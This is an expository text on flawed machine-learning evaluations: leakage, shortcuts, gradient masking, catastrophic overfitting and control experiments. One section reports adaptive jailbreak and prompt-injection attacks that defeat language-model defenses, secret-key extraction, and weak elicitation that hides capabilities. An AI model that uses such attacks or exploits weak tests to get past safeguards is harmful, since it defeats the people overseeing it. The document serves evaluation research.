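A grader's mistake can raise or lower a score, depending on what the score counts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a 2026 study of defenses for language models, the grader sometimes returned no verdict on whether a response was harmful. Counting those cases as failed attacks would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points per defense, and so overstated safety. The researchers instead passed 240 undecided responses to a second grader from another developer, which returned a verdict on all of them and classified 167 as harmful.

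Cutting a model's input short can also lower its score. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examined datasets that researchers use to test whether language models can find security flaws in software. About 49% of the flawed functions were longer than 512 *tokens* (the word fragments that these models process), a common limit in this research, and 29% were longer than 1,024. If the evaluator cuts off the end of a function and the flaw was there, the model is marked wrong for missing code it never received.

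Leaks and shortcuts more often raise scores, but they can also lower them. A shortcut lowers the score when the cue points to the wrong answer. The invented classifier would score 35% on a test in which no background fitted the animal, compared with 40% when backgrounds are random. The score on a test set built to expose a shortcut is therefore not a measure of the model's general skill.

Gradient masking cannot make measured robust accuracy lower than the true value, because any attack within the perturbation budget gives an upper bound on it. If the measured figure is too low, either the attack violated the threat model, as in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report, or the evaluator miscounted.

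A score can also be accurate but come from a different model than the reader assumes. Evertz and colleagues had language models guard a secret key and made 1,000 attempts to extract it from each. The attempts succeeded 4.6% of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% against another. If a paper gives only the name "GPT-3.5 Turbo", readers can't tell which result applies to the version they use. The typology of leakage, shortcuts and masking omits this problem and faulty graders, so it is not a complete list of what can go wrong in a test.

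### Where earlier schemes put each failure

Earlier classifications of evaluation failures had broader purposes. Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, drew on 107 survey papers and divided failures into problems of *internal validity*, which arise within a single benchmark, and problems of *external validity*, which arise when researchers apply its results to another benchmark or to the wider task. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, listed ten pitfalls by project stage and looked for them in 30 papers from leading security conferences. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *The worst of both worlds*, also classified failures by stage to compare machine learning with social psychology.

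| Scheme | Data leakage | Shortcuts | Failed searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Internal validity | External validity | No category |
| Arp and colleagues | Data snooping | Spurious correlations | Nearest: inappropriate threat model |
| Hullman and colleagues | Evaluation | Choice of model | No category |

All three schemes include leakage. Arp and colleagues found it at least partly present in 73% of the papers, making it one of the most common problems. They treat sampling bias as a separate pitfall, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan count it as leakage. Liao and colleagues place leakage among the internal problems. They mention that 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100 have duplicates in the training set, and that removing the duplicates lowered models' performance by as much as a relative 14%.

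The line between internal and external validity is harder to apply to individual cases. Liao and colleagues treat label leakage as an internal problem, and their example is a model that predicts whether somebody has a bank account from data that include an account number. They treat it as an external problem when X-ray models detect a collapsed lung by the tube used to treat it. But the account number and the tube both result from the outcome the model is supposed to predict, so both are leaks.

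Shortcuts also appear in all three schemes. Arp and colleagues show how one arises in detecting malicious Android apps. Many harmless apps in the available data come from Google's store, while many malicious ones come from Chinese app markets. They combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store with 1,000 malicious ones, taken either from Chinese markets or from the same store.

| Detector | Malicious apps from | Accuracy | Share of malicious apps detected |
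|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Chinese markets | 99.4% | 96.4% |
| DREBIN | Google's store | 98.0% | 84.6% |
| OPSEQS | Chinese markets | 97.2% | 88.3% |
| OPSEQS | Google's store | 94.8% | 73.4% |

The address of Google's store was among the five features that most strongly indicated a harmless app, so at least one detector had partly learned to recognize where apps came from. Biased sampling created this cue. The problem barely showed in overall accuracy, because harmless apps outnumbered malicious ones ten to one. Apps from the two sources may also differ in how hard they are to detect, so the shortcut may not explain the whole drop.

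Arp and colleagues marked spurious correlations as present in 20% of the papers. The true share could be higher, because the reviewers often could not tell whether such correlations were present if a paper did not try to explain its model's decisions.

Hullman and colleagues describe shortcut learning as a mismatch between the properties people consider essential and those the model uses. They argue that this mismatch can occur without any failure in the learning procedure or in the model's ability to generalize, which agrees with placing the fault in the task. They add that researchers rarely specify the population behind a benchmark precisely enough for others to draw a new sample from it. A critic who finds a lower score on other data therefore can't easily prove the original claim wrong, because its defenders can reply that the new data are different.

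None of the three schemes has a category that fits a failed search. Liao and colleagues mention adversarial robustness in their main discussion only as a field where a simple older method, stopped early in training, did as well as newer ones. Hullman and colleagues discuss vulnerability to adversarial examples as a weakness of models, and do not consider that a test might miss it. The closest category is Arp and colleagues' "inappropriate threat model", which they found at least partly present in more than half of the papers. It covers researchers who did not consider attacks on their system. A team that ran PGD against a masked model and believed the result would be wrong even though it had considered attacks. Arp and colleagues' definition of the pitfall does not describe this mistake, but their advice to assume an attacker who adapts to the system would help such a team.

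The gap probably comes from the schemes' starting point. Liao and colleagues define a learning problem as a set of inputs with correct outputs, together with a metric. The test inputs for clean accuracy all exist before the evaluation begins, but robust accuracy depends on inputs that an attack must create. An evaluator with flawless data and a suitable metric can therefore still get the wrong value for robust accuracy.

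More recent schemes have not filled this gap. Evertz and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind the ten pitfalls, listed nine pitfalls for research on language models and security. They reviewed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024, and found leakage present or likely in 65% and spurious correlations in 31%. In more than half of the papers in that 65%, leakage was only likely, for instance because the test data had been online before the model's training ended. The nine pitfalls don't include weak attacks, although the researchers warn that vague prompts can hide a model's vulnerabilities. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (Henry, 2026) proposes four kinds of invalid evaluation for language models, which include neither leakage nor a failed search.

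### Failed searches in language-model evaluation

A search for adversarial examples can fail because of gradient masking in the model or because the evaluator chose a poor attack. In either case, we can't infer from the failure that the model is robust. A poor choice of attack can cause this problem even in evaluations that don't use gradients.

Defenses against *jailbreaks* are an example. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. A related attack, *prompt injection*, hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks, prompt injection or both, using attacks that adapt to the defense. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. In the original tests, which used fixed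 or weak attacks, the reported success rates were near zero for most of the defenses.

This resembles the defeat of the image defenses from 2018, but the result does not show that the language-model defenses masked gradients. A fixed collection of old jailbreaks can fail because the defense's designers knew about them. Under the typology, such a collection is a legitimate test set for the claim "this defense stops these prompts" but a very weak search for counterexamples to the claim "this defense stops jailbreaks".

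Giving the attacker only one turn also limits the search. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another, observes its responses and changes its approach from round to round. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was between 0% and 1%. An evaluator who stopped there might call the defender secure without having tested it against an attacker that learns from refusals.

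The logic of gradient masking carries over to language models better than the mathematics does. An attack on an image classifier has a precise limit on how much it can change the image, and everyone can agree on whether the label is wrong. A jailbreak can use almost any text, and someone has to judge whether the response is harmful. A robustness claim about a language model therefore has to state which attackers it covers and how the grader decides what is harmful, because otherwise the maximum that the attack search might miss is undefined.

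*Machine unlearning* involves a similar claim. Developers alter a trained model to remove certain knowledge, such as private data or dangerous instructions, and then ask it questions to check. If it fails to answer, the knowledge may be gone, or the questions may have failed to bring it out. A model that still has the knowledge but refuses the evaluator's questions would pass a narrow test. A failure to answer is stronger evidence if the evaluator also tried other wordings, other languages and hints, and considered an attacker who could briefly retrain the model.

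The same problem affects claims that a model *cannot* do something. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing time. If capability means the best performance that any allowed method of elicitation can achieve, then

measured performance ≤ max over allowed e of performance(f, e)

where f is the model and e a method of elicitation. A failed search here makes the score too low, whereas a failed attack makes robust accuracy too high. In safety testing, though, both errors are reassuring. An evaluator who overlooks a harmful change believes that the model is robust, and one who overlooks a good prompt believes that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

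According to Angulo and colleagues, better elicitation often produces larger gains than moving to the next generation of models. They conclude that a statement such as "the model cannot do this", without an elicitation budget, describes the limits of the testing setup. They consider a report complete if it gives the software that ran the model, its version, the budget, the number of attempts, and how the evaluators combined those attempts into a result.

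Only about five of the 38 documents in the audit (13%) met that standard, although 92% mentioned elicitation in some way. The 13% figure is uncertain because it rests on so few documents and because the two coders often disagreed about how much detail was enough to identify the software. Still, the large difference between mentioning a budget and fully reporting it probably isn't due to the coding.

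Angulo and colleagues also observe that research on contamination and research on elicitation rarely cite each other. Contamination research appears mostly at language processing and machine learning conferences, and elicitation research mostly in AI safety. Evaluators can therefore carefully keep test answers away from a model but not report how hard they tried to get it to solve the problems. If the score is low, readers cannot tell whether the model lacked the ability or the evaluators failed to elicit it.

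## Single-step adversarial training, where all three occur together

The animal classifier in the invented example had three unrelated faults, but one cause can produce a leak, a shortcut and gradient masking in the same model. This can happen in *single-step adversarial training*, a way to make image classifiers robust that takes little compute. The method computes its attack from the gradients of the model it is training, so the model can reach a low loss by making the attack harmless.

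### Adversarial training and its cheap form

Adversarial training fits a model to training images that an attack has altered. Mądry and colleagues used PGD as the attack. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) reports that training with PGD is about ten times slower than ordinary training, because each PGD step needs another forward and backward pass through the network.

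The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) takes one step that uses the whole perturbation budget:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ loss(f(x), y))

If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, the FGSM step would be the worst allowed change. Each pixel would add its slope times its change to the loss, so moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss would give the largest total. In the two-pixel cat model, with ε = 0.04, FGSM goes from (0.56, 0.53) directly to (0.52, 0.57), the corner that PGD reached in two steps. But if the loss curves sharply between the picture and the edge of the budget, which plain FGSM training does nothing to prevent, the slope at the picture is a poor guide to the loss at the edge.

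### An attack that gives away the label

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied single-step training to Inception v3, a standard classifier, on ImageNet. They trained one network with FGSM and another with a variant that steps toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table shows each network's accuracy against the attack used to train it, with budgets on a 0 to 255 scale.

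| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step toward the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The first network was up to 12 points more accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones, so the attack was less effective than no attack.

This happens because the FGSM formula uses the correct label, y, to compute the perturbation. In the two-pixel model, FGSM darkens the first pixel and brightens the second if the label is "cat", and does the opposite if it is "not cat". A network that can detect which pattern FGSM added can work out the label without recognizing the animal.

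Kurakin and colleagues call this *label leaking*. They define a picture's label as leaked if the model correctly classifies the adversarial version made with the true label but misclassifies a corresponding version made without it. This is data leakage in the ordinary sense, because a real attacker may well know the true label but has no reason to help the model find it.

The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, including one that used the label, presumably because several steps produce a less predictable pattern. For evaluation, Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label in the formula with the model's most likely answer.

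That remedy works poorly for training. A network trained on this version of FGSM was 40% to 43% accurate under ordinary FGSM, compared with 37% to 41% for a network without adversarial training. For training, the researchers preferred to step toward the least likely class or a random one.

A leak can also be too small to raise adversarial accuracy above clean accuracy. When Kurakin and colleagues re-examined an older MNIST classifier, they found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits. The attack caused far more errors than the leak prevented, so the accuracy looked normal and nobody had noticed the leak.

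### The degenerate minimum

Stepping toward the least likely class removed the label leaking but did not make the model robust. In another test at ε = 16, a network trained this way kept 73.9% accuracy under the single-step attack but 1.5% under an iterative version with 20 small steps, hardly more than the 0.7% of a network without adversarial training. Kurakin and colleagues suspected that robustness to iterative attacks might require much larger models.

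Tramèr and colleagues found another reason. Single-step training minimizes the loss on x_adv, the picture that the attack returns, and that loss can be low in two very different ways. In the first, the model is robust:

loss(f(x_adv), y) ≈ max over allowed δ of loss(f(x + δ), y) ≈ 0

In the second, the attack is bad:

loss(f(x_adv), y) ≪ max over allowed δ of loss(f(x + δ), y)

Tramèr and colleagues call the second solution a *degenerate minimum*. The training procedure calculates only the left-hand side, so it cannot distinguish the two solutions. They compare this to *reward hacking*, in which an AI system scores well on its objective through behavior its designers did not intend. The comparison fits because the objective was low loss under attack, and training lowered that loss partly by weakening the attack.

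They measured the effect on 1,000 test pictures, using the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained.

| Measurement | Ordinary training | Single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss under the single-step attack, as a share of the highest loss found | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity between single-step and iterative perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average size of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

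The highest loss found came from an iterative attack, which may have missed the true maximum, so the shares of that maximum may be even lower. Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, so after the training the single step was nearly perpendicular to the better attack. The gradient was larger than before, whereas in the ballot classifiers it had vanished, but it pointed in an unhelpful direction because the loss surface had sharp bends close to the picture.

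An attack can fail because the model resists it or because its perturbations have become weak. To tell which, Tramèr and colleagues tested the perturbations on Inception v4, a different network with no defense. Its error rate was 39% with perturbations computed on the ordinary Inception v3 but only 31% with those computed on the adversarially trained network, so the perturbations had become weaker in general.

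Adding a random step before the gradient step exposed the weakness. The random step used half the budget and moved the picture away from the bends, and the trained network's error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so the gradient at the original picture was a worse guide than a random direction. Against a second adversarially trained network, two gradient steps did slightly better than the random start, so the gradient is not always worse than a random direction.

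Tramèr and colleagues also tested their explanation by computing some of the training attacks on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training could not affect. The single-step attack's share of the highest loss rose from 7% to 13% in one version of the experiment and 18% in another. This is good evidence that the masking came from computing the attacks on the model being trained. The change did not make the networks robust, since the attack with the random start still worked about as well as before.

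### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training had a poor reputation until Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that it could produce networks about as robust as those from PGD training if it used a random start and a well-chosen step size. They also described a failure they named *catastrophic overfitting*, in which a network gains robustness for several *epochs* (passes through the training data) and then suddenly loses it. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli define it as a sharp rise in accuracy under the weak attack used in training and a simultaneous sharp fall under a stronger one.

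Both jumps appear in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023), in which He, Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without catastrophic overfitting | 75.2% | 50.0% | 41.5% |
| With catastrophic overfitting | 75.9% | 99.3% | 0.1% |

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that a short step in the FGSM direction fools such a network more often than the full step. For example, the network might misclassify an image after a change of 3/255 but classify it correctly again at 8/255. FGSM tests only the full step, so it misses the error at the smaller one.

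The collapse looks instantaneous in ordinary training logs, which have one entry per epoch. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved networks every 100 batches or more often. Over one stretch of 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0. Finer measurements showed that this similarity began falling 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. After the collapse, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% even though ten-step PGD broke the network, so a slightly stronger attack of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

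Pan also compared each network with a running average of its recent weights, and the averaged network stayed robust throughout. Moving from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones removed about 70% of the robustness but never changed the training loss by more than 7.5%. Pan concludes that the weights drift into the collapsed state because the training loss barely changes, not because that state is a better solution.

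This may be right about the onset, but it doesn't show that the collapse never lowers the training loss. Pan used softened labels, which keep the loss well above zero, so 7.5% of the loss is a larger share of the reduction still possible. He and colleagues' network also ended with 99.3% accuracy under its training attack, about twice the figure for a network that hadn't collapsed.

Single-step training can avoid this outcome. Pan's method resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy on held-out images under ten-step PGD falls more than 8 points below its best. It reached 50.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, level with the best multi-step method in the comparison. Plain FGSM training reached 37.3%, even using the best checkpoint from each run. None of Pan's four runs collapsed, but that result is also consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The PGD check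 can also miss a collapse. In an earlier run without the resets, a network lost its robustness on the test set while still scoring well under PGD on the held-out images.

### Causing the collapse with an easy feature

To find out what sets off the collapse, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, changed the data. They gave each class its own simple pattern v(y), with a value of 1 or −1 at every pixel, and added it to every picture of that class at strength β:

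x_new = x + β · v(y)

The pattern identifies the class perfectly, so a network could ignore the rest of the picture. But an attacker with budget ε can erase it completely if β is no larger than ε. With budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, at which FGSM training on the original CIFAR-10 pictures does not collapse, the outcome depended on how β compared with ε:

- When β was much smaller than ε, the network ignored the pattern, and its robust accuracy was about the same as on the original pictures.
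- When β was much larger than ε, the pattern survived any attack. The network could rely on it alone and was highly robust.
- When β was close to ε, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

In the third case, the pattern is useful but not sufficient for robust classification, so a robust network must also use what the picture shows. The researchers tested which of these their networks used by removing the patterns from pictures or replacing them with the pattern of another class. With β at 8/255 and ε at 6/255, PGD training produced a network that used both the pattern and the picture, while ordinary training produced one that used only the pattern. FGSM training at first behaved like PGD training, but after the collapse, around the eighth epoch, its network used only the pattern.

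Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that combining the two kinds of feature requires a more curved loss surface, and that the curvature eventually makes FGSM ineffective. Once the attack no longer penalizes reliance on the easy pattern, the network drops the harder features. In their measurements, curvature rose under both training methods but leveled off under PGD, and the FGSM network ended with about 100 times as much curvature as the PGD network. When they removed everything in the pictures that overlapped with the patterns, the network no longer needed to combine the two kinds of feature. Curvature then stayed low, and no setting they tried led to a collapse. This second intervention makes the explanation much more convincing than the correlation between curvature and collapse would alone.

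They call catastrophic overfitting a "learning shortcut". It is also a shortcut in the typology's sense, because accuracy under FGSM is meant to test robust classification, but a model can pass with a rule based on the pattern once FGSM has stopped working.

It is less clear which features in natural pictures have the same effect as the added pattern. Removing fine texture from CIFAR-10 prevented the collapse at a budget of 8/255 and raised robust accuracy from 0% to 47%. Robust accuracy remained at 0% at 16/255, so fine texture cannot be the whole cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports a similar loss of harder features without any added pattern. After the collapse, a network had almost completely lost the features that several classes share.

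The masking can also be stronger than in the usual collapse. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added patterns to ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, even PGD failed to find adversarial examples for some collapsed networks, but AutoAttack found them.

### Networks that follow the attack's label

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call the FGSM perturbations of a collapsed network meaningless because they look like noise and no longer resemble the class patterns. Using an experiment that resembles label leaking, He and colleagues dispute this. They gave each picture a random label, perturbed the picture with FGSM using that label, and checked whether the network then predicted the label. Random labels match a network's predictions 10% of the time by chance, and FGSM should lower that figure because it pushes the picture away from the given label.

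In networks that had collapsed at a budget of 16/255, the prediction matched the random label more than 90% of the time. These networks were classifying the perturbation and largely ignoring the picture. At 8/255 the figure was at most about 40%, so the label in the perturbation had less influence and the picture still mattered. A perturbation that looks like noise to a person can therefore contain a label that the network can detect. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, Pan and three colleagues add that the label information from some pictures' perturbations can transfer to other pictures.

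The ability to detect the label can be concentrated in a small part of the network. When He and colleagues disabled one of the 64 filters in the first layer, accuracy under FGSM fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 points.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, traced the behavior to large weights in the first few layers. They call the decision rules that depend on these weights *pseudo-robust shortcuts*, because they work against single-step attacks but not against stronger ones. Deleting the largest 10% of the weights in those layers lowered FGSM accuracy by 22% and brought PGD accuracy back to 2.65%. Deleting small weights had almost no effect. These results help locate the shortcut, but removing it restored very little of the network's lost robustness.

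In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a *backdoor*, a hidden pattern that makes a model give a preset answer. They suspected that the perturbations for each class share such a pattern, so they penalized perturbations that resembled their class average. For FGSM training with a random start and a budget of 16/255, the penalty raised final accuracy under PGD from 0% to 34%. The result is consistent with their theory but does not prove it, because a penalty on unusually large weights, which does not involve labels, worked just as well.

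He and colleagues consider the network's use of this label information a primary cause of the collapse, but the timing suggests that this use may partly be a consequence. In their experiments, the share of predictions that matched the random label kept rising after the collapse began, whereas Pan found that FGSM was losing its direction before robustness fell. Perhaps masking comes first, the network then learns to use the label in the now harmless perturbation, and this keeps FGSM harmless. That order is a guess, because the measurements come from separate experiments.

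### One score and three wrong conclusions

The 99.3% accuracy under FGSM of He and colleagues' collapsed network could support three conclusions, and all of them would be wrong.

| Artifact | Wrong conclusion from 99.3% | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | The network would do as well if the attack did not supply the answer | It is right on only 75.9% of clean pictures |
| Shortcut | It classifies pictures by what they show | Up to about 40% of predictions match a random label used in the attack |
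| Gradient masking | Almost no allowed change causes an error | PGD reduces accuracy to 0.1% |

The typology classifies artifacts by the conclusion that fails, so a single cause can belong in all three rows, and there is no point in choosing just one for this network.

In most evaluations, the data, the task and the search for errors are separate. In single-step adversarial training, FGSM searches for errors and also produces the altered pictures used to train and test the network. A fault in the attack is therefore also a fault in the data, and if the attack's changes reveal the correct label, the network can do the task without being robust.

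The artifacts can still occur separately. Defenses that mask gradients by design do so without revealing any label. Kurakin and colleagues fixed label leaking by training with the least likely class, and accuracy under attack no longer exceeded clean accuracy, but their network still masked gradients. The test was therefore still unsound, since the network's accuracy was 73.9% on it and 1.5% under a better attack.

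## Checks on cases whose correct outcome is known in advance

After the collapse in single-step adversarial training, 99.3% accuracy under attack meant only that the attack had stopped working. An evaluator could have discovered this by running the same attack on a network known to have adversarial examples. Scientists call this a *positive control*, a case where the effect is known to be present and a working test must detect it. In a *negative control*, the effect is known to be absent and a working test must find nothing.

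*Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning* recommends such controls because learning algorithms readily exploit experimental artifacts. UCSF's *Training computers to think more like scientists* describes one that Kangway Chuang ran on a program that predicts the outcomes of chemical reactions. Chuang replaced the chemical data with random numbers and had the program predict the outcomes again. Equally good predictions would have shown that the program did not need the chemical data.

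High accuracy can come from a leak or a shortcut, so the evaluator removes the legitimate signal from the data and checks that accuracy falls to chance. High robust accuracy needs the opposite control because it means that the attack found few weaknesses, which could be due to gradient masking. The evaluator therefore plants a weakness in the model and checks that the attack finds it.

### Planting an adversarial example

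Researchers usually show that a robustness evaluation was too weak by breaking the defense with a better attack. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) propose testing the original attack instead. They compare this to refuting a proof, which requires only pointing out a faulty line, not proving the opposite.

Most image classifiers turn a picture into a list of numbers, its *features*, and then calculate the class scores in a last layer as weighted sums of those features. The *binarization test* replaces only the last layer, so anything in the earlier layers that hinders the attack stays in place. For each test picture, the evaluator follows these steps:

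1. Draw random *inner points* well inside the perturbation budget and random *boundary points* exactly at its edge.
2. Compute the features of all these points with the unchanged layers.
3. Train a new last layer to put the picture and the inner points in one class and the boundary points in another. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this picture.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its outputs have the same range as the original ones, since very large or small outputs can defeat an attack.
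5. Run the original attack on the new classifier.

Every boundary point is within the budget and has a different class from the picture, so an adversarial example certainly exists. The test score is the share of pictures for which the attack finds one. Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95.

In the two-pixel cat model with rounding, the picture is (0.56, 0.53), the inner points are less than 0.01 away, and the boundary point is (0.52, 0.57). Rounding turns the picture and all inner points into (0.6, 0.5) and the boundary point into (0.5, 0.6), so a new last layer can easily separate them. But the gradient is still zero, so PGD never moves and fails the test. With BPDA, which treats the slope of the rounding as 1, PGD moves toward the boundary point and passes.

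Some defenses add a *detector* that rejects suspicious pictures, which an attack must also get past. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass the ordinary test, because a detector tuned for the original task may reject very little in the new one. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the attack must find an adversarial example that the detector rejects.

They applied the test to 13 published defenses, and the original evaluations of 11 failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of these. Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two themselves:

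- One attack found the planted example for only 4% of pictures. A programming error had let part of the network readjust itself during the attack. Fixing the error and using 75 steps instead of 20 produced a perfect test score, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.
- The other attack had ignored a detector, and it scored 0.26 on the ordinary test and 0.63 on the inverted one. An attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

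### What passing the test does not prove

Two flawed evaluations passed the binarization test. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluators used it to push pictures away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label. When the model was already wrong about a picture, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test cannot reveal this error because its two-class model classifies every unmodified picture correctly. Kurakin and colleagues had recommended using the predicted label to prevent label leaking. This is safe only if the evaluator also counts as errors all the pictures that the model misclassifies without an attack.

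In the other, the planted examples were too easy to find. To measure difficulty, Zimmermann and colleagues also run a random search with about as many tries as the attack, and here it succeeded more than 75% of the time. They advise starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. This gives evaluators a lot of freedom to make their own attack pass, so the attack's score means little unless they also report that random search does much worse.

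Even an attack that passes a hard version of the test may miss an adversarial example in the original model, because the planted examples may be easier to reach than the natural ones, especially if the original last layer contributed to the masking. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore describe passing as necessary but not sufficient.

When an attack fails the test, its failure to break a defense is poor evidence of robustness, but the defense isn't necessarily weak. Four of the improved attacks in the study broke their defenses but still failed the test. A better attack substantially lowered the measured robustness of all 13 defenses, so the study cannot show how often a sound evaluation of a truly robust model would fail the test.

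### Shuffling the labels

The simplest negative control for accuracy is to shuffle the labels at random, then train and test the model again. The inputs now contain no information about the labels, so *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who don't program, gives the expected AUC as about 0.5. If the score is clearly higher, the analysis is probably passing label information to the model.

Suppose a researcher has thousands of gene measurements from each of 100 patients and, before splitting the data, keeps the genes that correlate best with the diagnosis across all patients. If the researcher shuffles the diagnoses and repeats the whole procedure, some genes will still correlate with them by chance. Because the selection included the test patients, these genes also help to predict those patients' shuffled diagnoses, and the score stays above chance.

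The control detects this leak only if the researcher repeats the selection after shuffling. *Local brain connectome parameters across the spectrum of clinical cognitive decline* shuffled the diagnoses before any analysis and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. *Pan-cancer analyses reveal cancer-type-specific fungal ecologies and bacteriome interactions* shuffled just before building the models, so its control could not have detected a leak in an earlier step.

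Repeating the whole analysis also reveals how much luck can raise the score of a model chosen by its test score. On a balanced test of 100 yes-or-no questions, guessing gives 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of a hundred independent guessers would score about 62.5%, according to the formula for the best of K models.

Shuffling the labels does not reveal leaks that were already in the data. If a dataset contains the same photograph twice, the two copies receive unrelated labels, so memorizing one no longer helps with the other. The score falls to chance even though the duplicates remain. Shuffling also breaks the link between blood-pressure drugs and high blood pressure, and between a hospital's mark and pneumonia, so it misses illegitimate inputs and shortcuts.

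A shuffled-label control detects the leak caused by oversampling before the data is split if the researcher shuffles the labels before oversampling rather than after, because the copies of a row then share the same shuffled label. When each patient has a single diagnosis, shuffling diagnoses between patients rather than between images can also reveal that a model recognizes patients. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) sensibly advises looking for duplicate records if the shuffled score remains high, but a shuffled score at chance does not rule out duplicates.

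Researchers also use label shuffling to test whether the real score is higher than the shuffled scores. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes this as a test of whether a classifier has found real class structure. A leaky model can pass it easily, so it is not a test for leakage. In an example from *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) with simulated patients and mostly noisy inputs, adding each patient's average outcome as an input raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.92. This is far above the 0.5 expected with shuffled labels, but nearly all of the excess comes from the leak.

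Korkmaz also tested a faster method that keeps the model's predictions and shuffles only the labels used to score them. In simulated data with no real signal, it always flagged a planted noisy copy of the outcome, and it flagged two other leaks in 92% to 99% of cases. It also flagged about 8% of clean datasets. When the data contain a real signal, the method flags clean data much more often, so it cannot distinguish a leak from legitimate skill. Korkmaz's software searches for near-duplicates separately.

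The chance level for AUC can differ from 0.50. *When Wellness Stress Detection Enters Healthcare Workflows* reports that shuffling labels within each person gave an AUC of about 0.48 on two datasets but 0.30 on a third, which covered nurses. The nurses differed greatly in how often they were stressed, and shuffling within each person preserved those differences. A researcher who assumed a chance level of 0.50 would have misjudged any score on the third dataset.

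### When the legitimate signal is not really gone

A negative control is misleading if some legitimate signal survives in it. This problem arose in a dispute over a *Nature* paper that linked microbial DNA to cancer. In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, critics of the paper selected raw data in which every count was zero, covering 170 groups of microbes in 16,567 samples. A classifier can't learn anything from identical entries, but when the critics replaced the zeros with the values that the original team's processing had assigned to them, the team's code produced highly accurate cancer classifiers. The critics concluded that the processing had given each cancer type an artificial signature.

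The original team replied in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* that the processing had never received the cancer types. *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features* offers an explanation that doesn't require a leak. A common transformation takes the logarithm of each count and subtracts the sample's average logarithm. If zeros are first replaced with ones, each zero becomes minus that average. When samples of one cancer typically contain more microbes, their transformed zeros are typically lower, even though the calculation used neither labels nor other samples.

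The zeros were therefore not a clean negative control, because their processed values could contain legitimate information from other columns. The original finding remains unreliable, because the critics had also found that most of the reported bacteria were absent or far rarer than claimed. All the authors agreed to retract the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024).

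### Hiding part of the input

Another negative control withholds the part of the input that the skill requires. Natural language inference means judging whether one sentence (the *premise*) implies another (the *hypothesis*), which requires seeing both. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) trained a model on the hypotheses alone. In six of ten datasets, the model did significantly better than always giving the most common answer, apparently because the wording and grammar of the hypotheses contained clues to the answers.

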